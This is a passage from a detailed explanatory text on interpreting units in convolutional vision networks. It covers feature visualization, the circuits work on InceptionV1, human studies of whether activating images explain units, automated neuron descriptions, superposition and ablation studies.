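The first term is the unit's response *y* to each image. The second favours images that a separate model of natural photographs rates as likely. The third is the distance *d* between the two most similar images in the set, measured by how differently they activate the layer before. It uses the smallest distance because the average can be large even when the images form two tight clusters. The weight *λ* sets how much response the program gives up for variety. Cadena and colleagues tried a range of values and kept the largest for which the average response stayed above 90 per cent of the maximum.

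The first test of the method used a simulated complex cell whose invariance was imperfect. Without the third term, four of six images converged on the same best phase. With it, the six images were spread evenly over all phases.

The main experiment covered the second to eighth convolutional layers of VGG-19, the network that had best predicted V1 responses in an earlier study by some of the same researchers. In the fifth layer, the program could make the two most similar images 2 to 100 times more different while keeping at least 90% of the response. All 256 units in that layer were more invariant than units in a network of the same design with random weights. The other layers were also more invariant than the random network, so this invariance comes from training and not just from the architecture.

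The units were of two main kinds. Some respond to a texture wherever it falls in the receptive field. One of them, in the fifth layer, responds most strongly to a dark grid on a brighter background, whatever the grid's position or orientation. Others respond to a shape at a particular place and tolerate small distortions of it. One of these responds most strongly to a round form, in various sizes and colours, in the lower half of its receptive field.

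Cadena and colleagues measured both properties. For the first, they made one large texture whose crops drive the unit as strongly as possible on average, and compared the unit's response to those crops with its response to its own images. For the second, they averaged pairs of the unit's images pixel by pixel and tested whether the averages still drove it. A texture unit usually fails this test, because averaging two shifted grids jumbles the pattern. Units that did well on one measure tended to do badly on the other, most clearly in layers five to eight. Within those layers, tolerance to shifts also decreased with depth.

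ResNet-50, a later network trained on the same photographs, names objects about as well as VGG-19, but its early layers had less invariance overall and almost no texture units of this kind. So even in early layers, an explanation for a unit in one network may not carry over to another.

Cadena and colleagues chose the 90 per cent threshold by looking at the images. A different threshold would give a different amount of invariance, although it would affect the comparison with random weights less. A more important limit is that the method produces six pictures, and a person still has to work out what they have in common.

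They also applied the method to a three-layer network trained on recordings from monkey V1 and found only the known simple and complex cell types. They concluded that V1 cells probably have no other major invariances. But the network did not predict the recordings perfectly, so it may have missed an invariance that the cells have.

### Separate filters for space and channels

Some newer networks split each convolution into two steps. The depthwise step slides a separate small filter over each channel. The pointwise step then computes weighted sums across the channels, separately at each position. With 7×7 filters and 96 channels in and out, an ordinary layer needs 7² × 96² = 451,584 weights, while the split version needs 7² × 96 + 96² = 13,920. Because each depthwise filter applies to only one channel, you can print it as a small grey picture at any depth in the network.

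These pictures are simple. *Unveiling the Unseen* reports that millions of depthwise filters, taken from all layers of various networks, cluster into only a few main shapes, similar to differences of Gaussians. On this basis, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues argue in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* that deep filters stay general rather than specialising in particular classes of object. In *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025) replaced a set of eight shapes with idealised filters from mathematical theory. One of the eight is a blob, one sharpens the image, and six measure differences between neighbouring positions. A network restricted to the idealised filters named the objects in photographs almost as accurately as one with learned filters.

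So the spatial filters can be read even in deep layers. But if the same eight shapes recur at every depth, they can't explain why one unit responds to edges and another to dogs. Most of that difference has to come from the pointwise weights, which have no spatial layout to display as an image. The last stage of the network that Lindeberg and colleagues used has 768 channels, so each pointwise filter there is a list of 768 numbers, one for each channel, and each channel needs its own explanation.

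### Naming the units one layer at a time

Chris Olah and his colleagues at OpenAI tried to supply those explanations for InceptionV1. In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah compared a network to a computer program with all its variable names missing. Once you know what two units respond to, you can interpret the weight between them. The first layer's inputs are colours, which need no explanation, so you can start there and work upwards.

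To name a unit, the group looked at the photographs that activated it most strongly, at images made by activation maximization, and at its strongest connections to the layers before and after. They sorted all 1,056 units in the first five layers into families, such as units that respond to the same pattern at different orientations. This grouping saves work because an explanation of one member mostly holds for the others after a rotation.

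In the first layer, 85 per cent of the filters detect either lines or contrasting colours, according to *Distill: Early Vision in CNNs*, a summary in the newsletter Dynamically Typed. The second layer includes units much like complex cells, which add up the responses of pairs of striped filters with opposite signs. This is the two-pixel example in a trained network. Adding up the filters themselves would cancel each pair, but reading the connections one by one shows that the unit responds to either version of the edge.

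About a quarter of the units in the third layer respond to lines, and others to tiny curves and corners. The fourth layer adds units that respond to small circles and triangles, and others that respond to black-and-white areas. Nearly all the large weights of one such black-and-white unit are negative and come from colour units, so any colour suppresses it. The fifth layer has more than a dozen families of units, including ones for object boundaries, spirals, parted fur and very small heads.

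The group called these families ad hoc. They suspected that some were real groupings in the network but described others as categories of convenience. They had studied some units in great detail and others for only a few minutes.

### A curve detector, traced through its weights

The best-studied family is a group of ten units in the fifth layer that respond to curves, each at a different orientation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report in *Zoom In* that these units respond best to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. These curve units get their main inputs from fourth-layer units that respond to simpler curves, and from units that respond to lines.

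A 5×5 grid of weights connects a simpler curve unit to a fifth-layer unit. If both prefer the same orientation, the positive weights lie along an arc with the same shape as the curve that the fifth-layer unit prefers, and the weights around the arc are negative or close to zero. The fifth-layer unit therefore responds more strongly when short pieces of curve line up to form a longer one. If the simpler unit prefers the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative. The other fifth-layer units in the family have the same pattern, rotated to match their preferred orientations.

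Olah and colleagues had to calculate this grid, because InceptionV1 compresses the channels with 1×1 filters before applying 5×5 filters. They multiplied the two sets of weights together and ignored the rectifier between them. As the boundary unit shows, this can mislead, so they needed other evidence that their reading was right.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" gives seven arguments that certain units detect curves, six of which follow. Images optimized to drive the units contain curves, and so do the photographs that drive them most. Drawn curves also drive the units strongly, while straight lines and sharp corners don't. When a photograph of a curve is rotated, one unit's response fades as the response of the unit tuned to the next orientation grows. The weights feeding into the units are consistent with detecting curves, and later layers use the units to build circles and spirals.

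The most convincing argument in *Curve Circuits* is that its explanation of curve detection can be used to build curve detectors. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) wrote a small program that set the roughly 50,000 weights of a new network by hand, based on that explanation. The handmade units respond to drawn curves much like the originals, over a range of radii and orientations. They don't reproduce the originals' tolerance to colour and texture, so the explanation covers how the original units detect the shape but not all of what they do.

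"Curve detector" is also a loose description. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examined one of the ten units on ordinary photographs. It was active in 11 per cent of cases, and most of those responses were weak. Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing the unit's responses. The strongest responses were nearly always to curves, but these were rare. When responses are weighted by size, clear and imperfect curves account for only 55 per cent of the total. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise, and found faint curves in many of the patches that Cammarata had labelled as having none. They also found that barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift the response by several standard deviations.

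### How the success changes with depth

Olah and colleagues say they base their view of units on thousands of hours of study. In the 2020 talk, Olah estimated that they understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80 per cent of the units in early vision. If early vision means the 1,056 units of the first five layers, his estimate implies that they understood about 850 units there and roughly a quarter of the units in the deeper layers. These are round numbers, and the group itself judged what counted as understanding, but the drop is large.

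The difficulty begins within the first five layers. Many units in the fifth layer respond to certain animal parts but also to many other things, so neither a simple pattern nor an object describes them.

Some deeper circuits are still readable. One, which spans four layers, responds to dog heads. It has separate units for left-facing and right-facing heads, which inhibit each other, and a later unit adds the two, again summing over cases but with dog heads in place of edges. When the researchers removed a unit for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals facing right, which is good evidence that the rest of the network uses the unit as the researchers thought.

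Filters get harder to interpret with each layer. A few lines of code can draw a test curve, but a test set of dog heads from all angles needs a 3D model. A mistake about one unit also affects the interpretation of every later unit that takes input from it. Many units respond to several unrelated things, so a single weight can have several meanings. Voss and colleagues add that researchers normally look only at the largest weights, and that nobody knows how much the many small ones matter.

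Later work has moved away from single units. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that some early units that nobody could interpret contribute to interpretable features. The deeper layers remain less clear. From the fourth layer on, InceptionV1 splits into parallel branches with different filter sizes, and similar units tend to collect in the same branch. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) gives examples of this grouping in the later layers, where he says it is still an enigma.

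## Do images that strongly drive a unit explain what it does?

Tracing a unit's weights back through the layers is slow and usually fails in the deeper layers. Most researchers therefore look instead for images that drive the unit strongly. Hubel and Wiesel did much the same when they moved slits of light around a screen until a cell fired. The search is easier in a network, because you can try a million photographs on a unit and calculate exactly how each pixel affects its response.

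### The photographs at the top of the ranking

The simplest method is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at the nine or so that drive the unit most strongly, cropped to the unit's receptive field. Because the photographs are real, the method can't produce a pattern that never occurs. But a crop shows everything in the receptive field, including whatever the unit ignores. In Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), the top nine patches for one fifth-layer unit seemed to have little in common, but the unit was responding to the grass behind the objects.

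The top-ranked images also leave out those that drive the unit a little less. For *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues built a tool that displays each unit's activity live while someone moves objects in front of a webcam. They found a fifth-layer unit whose top nine images showed dog faces, but it also responded to the flowers on a blanket. Another unit's top nine images were all human faces, but it also responded to cat and lion faces. Someone who saw only the top nine images would have described both units too narrowly.

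### Projecting a response back to the pixels

Zeiler and Fergus found the grass with a method that shows which parts of a patch contributed to the response. The program first runs the photograph through the network and records which position held the largest value in each max-pooling block. It then keeps one response of the unit, sets all others in that layer to zero, and works back through the layers to the pixels.

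At each layer, the deconvolutional network reverses the pooling by putting every value back at the position that held the maximum and filling the rest of the block with zeros. Next it replaces negative values with zero, since the rectified values in the original network can't be negative either. Finally it runs the layer's filters in reverse, so that each value adds a copy of its filter, multiplied by that value, to the layer below. The result looks like a piece of the original photograph in which the structures that contributed most stand out. For the grass unit, the result showed the grass and not the objects in front of it.

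Zeiler and Fergus had some evidence that these pictures were accurate. When they slid a grey square over a photograph, the activity of the channel they were examining fell sharply as the square covered the region the projection had picked out. In a network much like AlexNet, the pictures also showed that the first layer had few filters for medium spatial frequencies and that the second layer contained artefacts from the large stride of 4. When Zeiler and Fergus reduced the first layer's filters from 11 to 7 pixels and the stride to 2, the network became more accurate.

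The method can still fail for units that add up opposite filters. In the two-pixel network from the previous section, the later unit's response to the image (1, 0) is 1. The downward pass ignores which rectifiers were on, so it sends this 1 to both first-layer filters, and the sum of [1, −1] and [−1, 1] is again a blank picture. Networks with pooling do better because the recorded positions of the maxima tie the projection to the photograph. But each projection then explains only one response to one photograph, and you still have to generalise from a few examples to describe the unit.

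### Making an image by optimization

Activation maximization, which Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2009, needs no photographs. The program starts from some initial image, often random noise, and repeatedly changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises the unit's response. The goal is the image

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\big(a(x)-R(x)\big)$$

where *a*(*x*) is the unit's response to the image *x* and *R*(*x*) is a penalty for images that look unnatural. In practice, Yosinski and colleagues replaced the penalty with an operation *r*, such as a slight blur, which they applied after each step of size *η*:

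$$x\leftarrow r\Big(x+\eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}\Big)$$

Without any penalty, the optimization usually produces images with extreme pixel values, fine repetitive patterns and scattered copies of some motif. These images drive the unit very strongly, but people can't recognise anything in them. Yosinski and colleagues used several operations to reduce these problems. Shrinking all pixel values slightly at each step stops a few extreme pixels from dominating the image, and blurring removes fine patterns.

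The penalty therefore helps to determine what the picture looks like. Suppose a unit is a plain linear filter that is equally sensitive to a coarse pattern and a fine one, so each step adds the same amount *g* of both. Suppose also that the blur after each step keeps a fraction *b* of a pattern's strength *s*. The strength stops changing when *s* = *b*(*s* + *g*), which gives

$$s=\frac{b}{1-b}\,g$$

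If each step adds *g* to both the coarse and the fine pattern, and the blur then keeps 90 per cent of the coarse one and 10 per cent of the fine one, they settle at 9*g* and 0.11*g*. The finished picture shows the coarse pattern 81 times as strongly, although the unit responds equally to both.

Yosinski and colleagues described their penalties as a way to bias the images towards ones that people can interpret. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) objects that hand-designed penalties may introduce biases from outside the network, and proposes a method meant to avoid this. Still, optimization can find things that a ranking of photographs misses. The optimized images for the unit that responded to dogs and flowers contained traces of flowers, while its top nine photographs contained none.

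### Can people predict a unit's response from the pictures?

If the images that strongly drive a unit explain what it does, someone who has seen them should be able to predict how it responds to a new photograph. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to test this for hidden units. Participants saw reference images that drove a unit of InceptionV1 strongly and others that drove it weakly. They then saw two new photographs, one from the top and one from the bottom of a ranking by how strongly each drove the unit, and had to pick the one from the top. Participants who guessed would be right 50 per cent of the time.

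The ten participants in the main experiment were right 82 per cent of the time with synthetic reference images and 92 per cent with photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline. With photographs, they were also more confident and answered almost four seconds faster. Without any reference images, they did little better than guessing. In a second experiment with 23 people, specialists in convolutional networks did no better than lay people. When participants saw only one reference image, as in many publications, accuracy fell to 73 per cent for photographs and 65 per cent for synthetic images.

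The photographs may have had an advantage because the two test images were also photographs. The comparison is fair for predicting how a network will treat photographs, which is what most users care about, but it doesn't show that synthetic images are worse guides to how a unit responds to other kinds of images, such as drawings.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the same kind of test on 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. The smallest network, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), has 6.8 million weights, and the largest has 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. Accuracy with photographs as references was about 80 per cent for all nine, so the larger networks were no easier to explain, even though they have more units and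 might have had a separate one for each feature. The most recent designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. Synthetic images were again less helpful than photographs.

In most of the networks, a unit's depth hardly predicted its score. This seems to conflict with Olah's estimate that his group understood most units in the early layers and far fewer in the deeper ones, but the two-choice test requires much less understanding than Olah did. You can pick the right photograph because it looks like the reference images, without being able to say what the unit detects.

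The 80 per cent also depends on the test being easy, since the two photographs came from the extreme ends of the ranking. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with slightly less extreme photographs. The strong one now came from the 99th percentile, so it still drove the unit harder than 99 per cent of photographs. Accuracy dropped sharply when the reference images were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic. It fell further at the 95th percentile, and units that had been easy to predict in the first version were not always easy in the harder ones.

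This might be unfair to the method if a unit does one thing when strongly active and another when moderately active. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the distribution of the units' responses had a single peak and tapered off smoothly. That makes a sharp change in behaviour unlikely, but it doesn't rule out units that respond strongly to dogs and a little less to flowers.

### Newer tests on people

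The two-choice test itself is also flawed. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated it with the strongly activating reference images replaced by ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0 per cent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer, a network that relates patches of an image to each other instead of sliding filters over it. Participants can apparently rule out the photograph that resembles the weakly activating images without knowing what the unit prefers. In the study by Zimmermann and colleagues, ResNet-50 had scored 83 per cent and this transformer 80, but the transformer's score was further above its own baseline. So small differences between networks in the earlier studies don't mean much, and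 the 80 per cent overstates how well people understood the units.

Colin and colleagues designed two tests that don't allow this shortcut. Participants saw a synthetic image for a feature, nine photographs that drive it strongly, and a heatmap for each photograph showing where the feature is active. In one test, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. A click on a spot with average activity scored 50, and a click on the most active spot scored 100. In the other test, they described the feature in a few words, and the researchers measured how well the descriptions matched the images and each other.

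The features came from six vision transformers, and each was a direction in the network's activity that a sparse autoencoder had extracted, not a single unit. A transformer trained on labelled photographs scored 86 in the clicking test, while four networks of about the same size, trained without such labels as general-purpose models, scored between 71 and 80. People were most confident when describing features from one of these four, DINOv2, although it had the lowest clicking score and people's descriptions of its features agreed with each other the least. So people's confidence that they understand a feature is not a good measure of whether they do.

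The best predictor of a network's scores was how concentrated its features' activity was within the image. Accuracy at naming objects did not predict the scores, though with only six networks the comparison could have missed a moderate relationship. The tests also can't show which kind of picture helped, because everyone saw synthetic images and photographs together.

Other recent studies have tried to make better synthetic images. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a doctoral thesis, describes a test of one such method, MACO. The 174 participants saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and had to say which copy would drive the unit more. The kind of visualization they had seen beforehand significantly affected how often they were right. But all the units came from the output layer, where each unit stands for a known category, so the test gives little evidence about hidden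 units. *VITAL* (2025) introduced another method, and 58 participants judged that its images for hidden units matched strongly activating photographs better than MACO's did. A closer match makes a synthetic image easier to understand, but it doesn't by itself show that people can predict the unit's moderate responses.

### Synthetic images take a different path

A synthetic image could drive a unit strongly by activating earlier units that no ordinary photograph of the same thing would activate. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this on the output units of InceptionV1. They synthesized an image for a category such as "cat", ran it through the network, and compared the activity in each layer with that produced by photographs of cats. They scaled the similarity so that, on average, two photographs of the same category score 1 and two of different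 categories score 0.

In the first two thirds of the layers, the score was about 0, meaning that the synthetic cat was no more similar to photographs of cats than photographs of pizza were. The similarity rose only in the last third. Some mismatch in the early layers would be harmless, since a good drawing of a cat also has different edges and textures from a photograph. But the mismatch persists well beyond the early layers, so the network classifies the synthetic image as a cat largely through different processing than it uses for photographs.

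The experiment covers one network and one way of synthesizing images. Geirhos and colleagues also note that passing the check doesn't prove that a method is reliable, although failing it makes the method suspect. They showed separately that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its synthetic images show something completely different while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes.

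### How much could a perfect picture tell you?

Better optimization might remove the mismatch, so Geirhos and colleagues also asked what an ideal method could achieve. Suppose you have the images that drive a unit most and least, and you know its exact response to each. To predict its response to a new image, you can always guess the midpoint of those two responses, and your error will be at most half the range.

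Geirhos and colleagues proved that you can't be sure of doing better. Let *D* be any rule that turns the two images and their values into predictions. For every unit *f* there is another unit *f*′ with the same two images and the same two values, such that

$$\max_x\big|f'(x)-D(x)\big|\;\ge\;\frac{f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}}{2}$$

Images that strongly drive a unit don't let you reliably predict its response to a new image, even if you know that the unit belongs to a trained neural network or that its response never falls when a pixel gets brighter. In these cases, you can't even reliably tell from those images whether the response is closer to the unit's maximum or its minimum, though you can if you know that the response changes very slowly as the image changes. Among the functions considered, only constant functions and linear functions of a single input allow reliable predictions of the value.

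Linear functions of several inputs are not on the list. For example, two units might each take two pixels, with values between 0 and 1, as input. The first computes 0.9*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂ and the second computes 0.1*x*₁ + 0.9*x*₂. Both give their lowest response, 0, to the image (0, 0) and their highest, 1, to the image (1, 1). But the image (1, 0) gives 0.9 in the first unit and 0.1 in the second.

In the first layer, the best patch was a copy of the filter because we compared only patches with the same sum of squared pixel values. Geirhos and colleagues instead let every pixel go to its limit, so their best image shows only which weights are positive and which are negative. How much you can learn from the best image therefore depends partly on which images you allow.

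The theorem concerns the worst case, and it doesn't show that typical units in trained networks are so unpredictable. People do predict extreme responses better than chance. But Zimmermann and colleagues found that people's accuracy fell steeply for slightly less extreme photographs, as you would expect if a unit's peak were a poor guide to the rest of its responses.

Geirhos and colleagues consider synthetic images useful for exploring a network and forming hypotheses about it, but advise against using them to confirm a hypothesis. They recommend always combining these images with other evidence, such as photographs from a data set, though they note that people can also manipulate which photographs drive a unit most strongly.

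### Descriptions in words

Inspecting images for each unit by hand takes too long in networks with thousands of units, so researchers have automated the step of describing what the images have in common. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) review the main methods in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. Network Dissection, from 2017, compares the image regions where a unit is active with regions that people have outlined and labelled, then picks the label whose regions overlap best, so it can only use labels from that collection. MILAN, a later method, uses a small language model trained to describe the images that drive a unit most. CLIP-Dissect picks words using CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The most elaborate method, MAIA, is a language model that can run its own experiments on a unit, for instance by editing an image and checking whether the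 response changes.

Researchers usually evaluate such a description by showing people the images that drive the unit most and asking whether the description fits them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) explains with a small example why this is not enough. A unit responds to pets, and the test images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so the first three activate it.

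| Description | Share of activating images that fit the description | Share of images fitting the description that activate the unit | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The usual evaluation measures only the first of these shares, so it gives "animal" and "pet" the same score. Generating new images from the description and checking whether they activate the unit has the opposite weakness, because "dog" scores as well as "pet". The last column divides the number of images that both activate the unit and fit the description by the number that do at least one of the two, and only "pet" gets a perfect score. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 such measures by randomly removing half of the correct labels or adding as many wrong ones. Five responded reliably to both changes, including this overlap measure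 and ordinary correlation.

Measuring the correlation between a description and a unit's activity requires human judgements on images from the whole collection, including the many that hardly activate the unit. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues estimated that a crowdsourced comparison of the main methods would cost $108,000. They reduced this to $720 by choosing the most informative images and combining the raters' answers statistically. The best descriptions for two vision networks were weighted sums of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". These scored higher than the more fluent descriptions written by language models, which suggests that one phrase is often not enough to describe a unit.

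Generating images from a description is still a good way to catch descriptions that are simply wrong. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, did this for units in the second-to-last layer of several networks. For one unit, the photographs that drove it most suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Generated images of beards activated it at a rate of 26 per cent, against 98 per cent for curly coats. For ResNet-50, the average rate was between 45 and 58 per cent with earlier methods and 86 per cent with theirs. Their method has an advantage in this comparison because it uses the same test to throw out bad descriptions. The test also can't detect descriptions that are too narrow.

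Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, found a way to describe visual features without photographs. They worked with models that combine a vision transformer with a language model, and used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from the vision transformer. They gave the model a blank white image, added one feature to the activity at every position, and asked the language model what it saw, and its answer described the feature.

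On its own, steering did worse than describing the top photographs on most measures, but it avoided a mistake that Zeiler and Fergus had met with their grass unit. Ferrando and colleagues looked at the 300 features for which the two methods differed most in how well the description matched the active regions. For more than 40 per cent of these features, the language model named an animal when given the top photographs with a heatmap, while the steering description was of the background. For one feature, the photographs suggested a bird on a branch, and steering gave thin branches with berries. When everything outside the active region was hidden from the language model, the share fell to between 6 and 8 per cent. Combining steering with the top photographs gave the best scores overall. Researchers have also started to write verbal descriptions of neurons in monkey V1 and V4, as in *Letting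 the neural code speak* (2026).

### Which question the pictures answer

Explaining a unit can mean three things, and these methods mainly address one of them, which is what makes the unit respond. Even there, they mostly cover its strongest responses, although weaker responses are far more common, as they were for the curve detector in the previous section. Descriptions tested on the whole range of images do better here than pictures, because a bad description gets a lower score.

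Images that strongly drive a unit don't explain how it computes its response. Neither photographs nor synthetic images contain the unit's weights, and a synthetic image may activate the unit through earlier units that photographs hardly activate. Projecting the unit's activation back to the pixels comes closest because it uses the weights, but it shows only which parts of one photograph contributed, not how the layers combined them.

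Pictures and labels also don't show how the rest of the network uses a unit. Ji and colleagues point out that networks contain redundant units that contribute nothing to the final decision, and that a program for describing units may produce plausible phrases for these too. To find out whether a unit matters, you have to change its activity and see how the output changes, as Olah's group did when they removed a unit for right-facing dog heads. Steering is also an intervention, but it shows only what the language model outputs when a feature is added to a blank image, not how the network uses that feature when it processes a photograph.

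## Is the single unit the right thing to explain?

Labelling a unit with a word or phrase works best if the unit responds to one kind of thing, and many units don't. Olah and colleagues describe one in the tenth layer of InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The images optimized for this unit show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element, so a shared property such as a pair of round, shiny spots doesn't explain its responses. Researchers call a unit like this polysemantic.

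If a unit with five meanings feeds into another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them covers 25 possible connections, and you can't examine these separately.

A network sometimes mixes things in one unit even though it can tell them apart. InceptionV1's eighth layer has a unit that responds to cars, with windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several units that mainly respond to dogs, rather than keeping it in one unit. Olah and colleagues think this saves units for other tasks. As long as a car and a dog don't appear together, later layers can still distinguish them. They call this way of storing features superposition.

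### Three features in two units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the idea in networks small enough to understand completely. Such a network receives a list *x* of feature strengths, compresses it into a shorter list *h*, and tries to recover the original:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h+b)$$

Each column of *W* is the direction in which the network stores one feature, and *b* is a bias. Training makes *x*′ as close to *x* as possible.

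Suppose there are three features, but *h* has only two numbers, representing two units. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is a triangle, with their directions 120 degrees apart. If each direction has length 1 and the bias is zero, a feature present at strength 1 adds 1 to its own readout and cos 120°, or −0.5, to each of the others.

| Features present | Readout before the rectifier | After the rectifier |
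|---|---|---|
| One | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| One and two | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| One, two and three | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The network perfectly recovers a feature that appears alone, because that feature adds only negative values to the other readouts and the rectifier sets those to zero. When two features appear together, the network recovers each at half strength. When all three appear, their directions cancel and it recovers nothing.

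If feature one lies along the first unit's axis, that unit has the value 1 for feature one and −0.5 for each of the other two. The second unit has the value 0 for feature one, 0.87 for feature two and −0.87 for feature three. (These values can be negative because the toy network has no rectifier at this point.) Turning the triangle can't give each unit a single feature, because three directions 120 degrees apart can't all lie along two perpendicular axes. Each unit therefore responds to more than one feature, even though the network can tell the features apart.

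Whether sharing units reduces the error depends on how rare the features are. If each feature is present 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the triangle's average squared error is about 0.004, because when at least one feature is present, it is the only one 95 per cent of the time. Giving two features a unit each and dropping the third would produce an error of 1 whenever the third was present, or 0.05 on average. If each feature is present half the time, the triangle does slightly worse than dropping one (0.56 against 0.50).

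Trained networks behaved similarly. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features of different importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and did not store the rest. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so each feature adds about 0.3 to its neighbours' readouts. The network learned a negative bias that lets the rectifier remove this interference. Without a rectifier, a network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

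The networks also tended to give perpendicular directions to features that occurred together and opposite directions to features that never did. This fits the suggestion that cars can share units with dogs because the two rarely appear together. A layer with hundreds of units has room for many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units.

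All this work used synthetic data with features that the researchers had defined themselves, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. Polysemantic units are also weaker evidence for superposition than they might seem, because a layer with no more features than units could also produce them by storing each feature along a direction that mixes many units.

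### Is a unit better than a random direction?

If features are directions, a unit is the direction along one axis, and it isn't obvious why that axis should matter. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that units in vision models seemed no more interpretable than random weighted sums of units. There is still reason to expect units to be more interpretable, because the rectifier acts on each one separately. This makes the axes different from other directions and can lead training to line features up with them.

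Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested this with the labelling method from the previous section. Its labels cover about 1,200 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each unit *k*, the program finds the activity level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of image positions. The region above that level, *M*, is the unit's guess at where its concept is. The program compares it with the region *L* that people marked for concept *c*, summing over images:

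$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

This score is the overlap measure from the pet unit example, applied to pixels. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its score exceeds 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two regions of equal size pass if they share about 8 per cent of their area. Changing the threshold changes the number of detectors, but it didn't change how Bau and colleagues ranked the networks.

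They then took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places and rotated the layer's activity at random, so that each new "unit" was a weighted sum of all the old ones. Reversing the rotation before the next layer leaves the network's outputs, and so its accuracy, unchanged. But the rotated layer had detectors for 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts. Training therefore aligns some features with units, and a unit is a much better place to look for them than a random direction.

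The method can't show that a unit has only one meaning, because it keeps only the best label. A unit that responds to both cats and cars could pass as a cat detector. Raters also accepted the method's labels less often than labels written by other people. For the last layer, the figures were 71 and 91 per cent, counting only units that raters had found interpretable.

### Removing units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether a network relies more on units with a clear preference. They measured preference by comparing a channel's average activity for its favourite class, *μ*max, with its average for all other classes, *μ*−max:

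$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

A channel whose average response is 3 to dogs and 1 to everything else has a selectivity of 0.5, and one that responds only to dogs has a selectivity of 1. A channel's importance was measured by ablation, which means setting the channel to zero and recording how much the network's error on new images rises.

Morcos and colleagues found that removing highly selective channels from convolutional networks trained on two sets of photographs did no more damage than removing other channels. In the networks trained on the smaller set, CIFAR-10, a channel's selectivity was negatively correlated (−0.428) with the damage done by removing it. Networks trained with batch normalization, a common step that rescales each channel's activity during training, had much lower channel selectivity and were damaged less by the removal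 of channels than networks trained without it.

These results concern selectivity for whole classes, and Morcos and colleagues didn't test features such as curves or fur. The error over all classes also barely changes when a network loses a single class. If a network is trained on 1,000 classes and you remove a unit that matters for only one of them, overall accuracy can fall by at most a tenth of a percentage point, even if the network can no longer recognise that class.

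*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured accuracy on each class separately and found that removing some individual units clearly hurt accuracy for specific classes. Units were more specialised for particular classes than randomly rotated directions were, but their advantage over random directions was small for overall accuracy. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) extended Network Dissection to a network trained on scenes and found units matching a wide range of objects. It also removed units to show that some interpretable ones affect the network's output.

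Other removal studies disagree with each other. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reviews several, including one in which removing a selective unit worsened performance on particular classes, though not always the unit's preferred class. In that study, gains on other classes often made up for the loss. The paper argues that removal can show whether a trained network uses its selective units, but not whether it had to learn them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that removing class-selective units reduces accuracy more early in training than later.

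Removal also has a blind spot. If several units carry a feature together, removing one of them may change very little.

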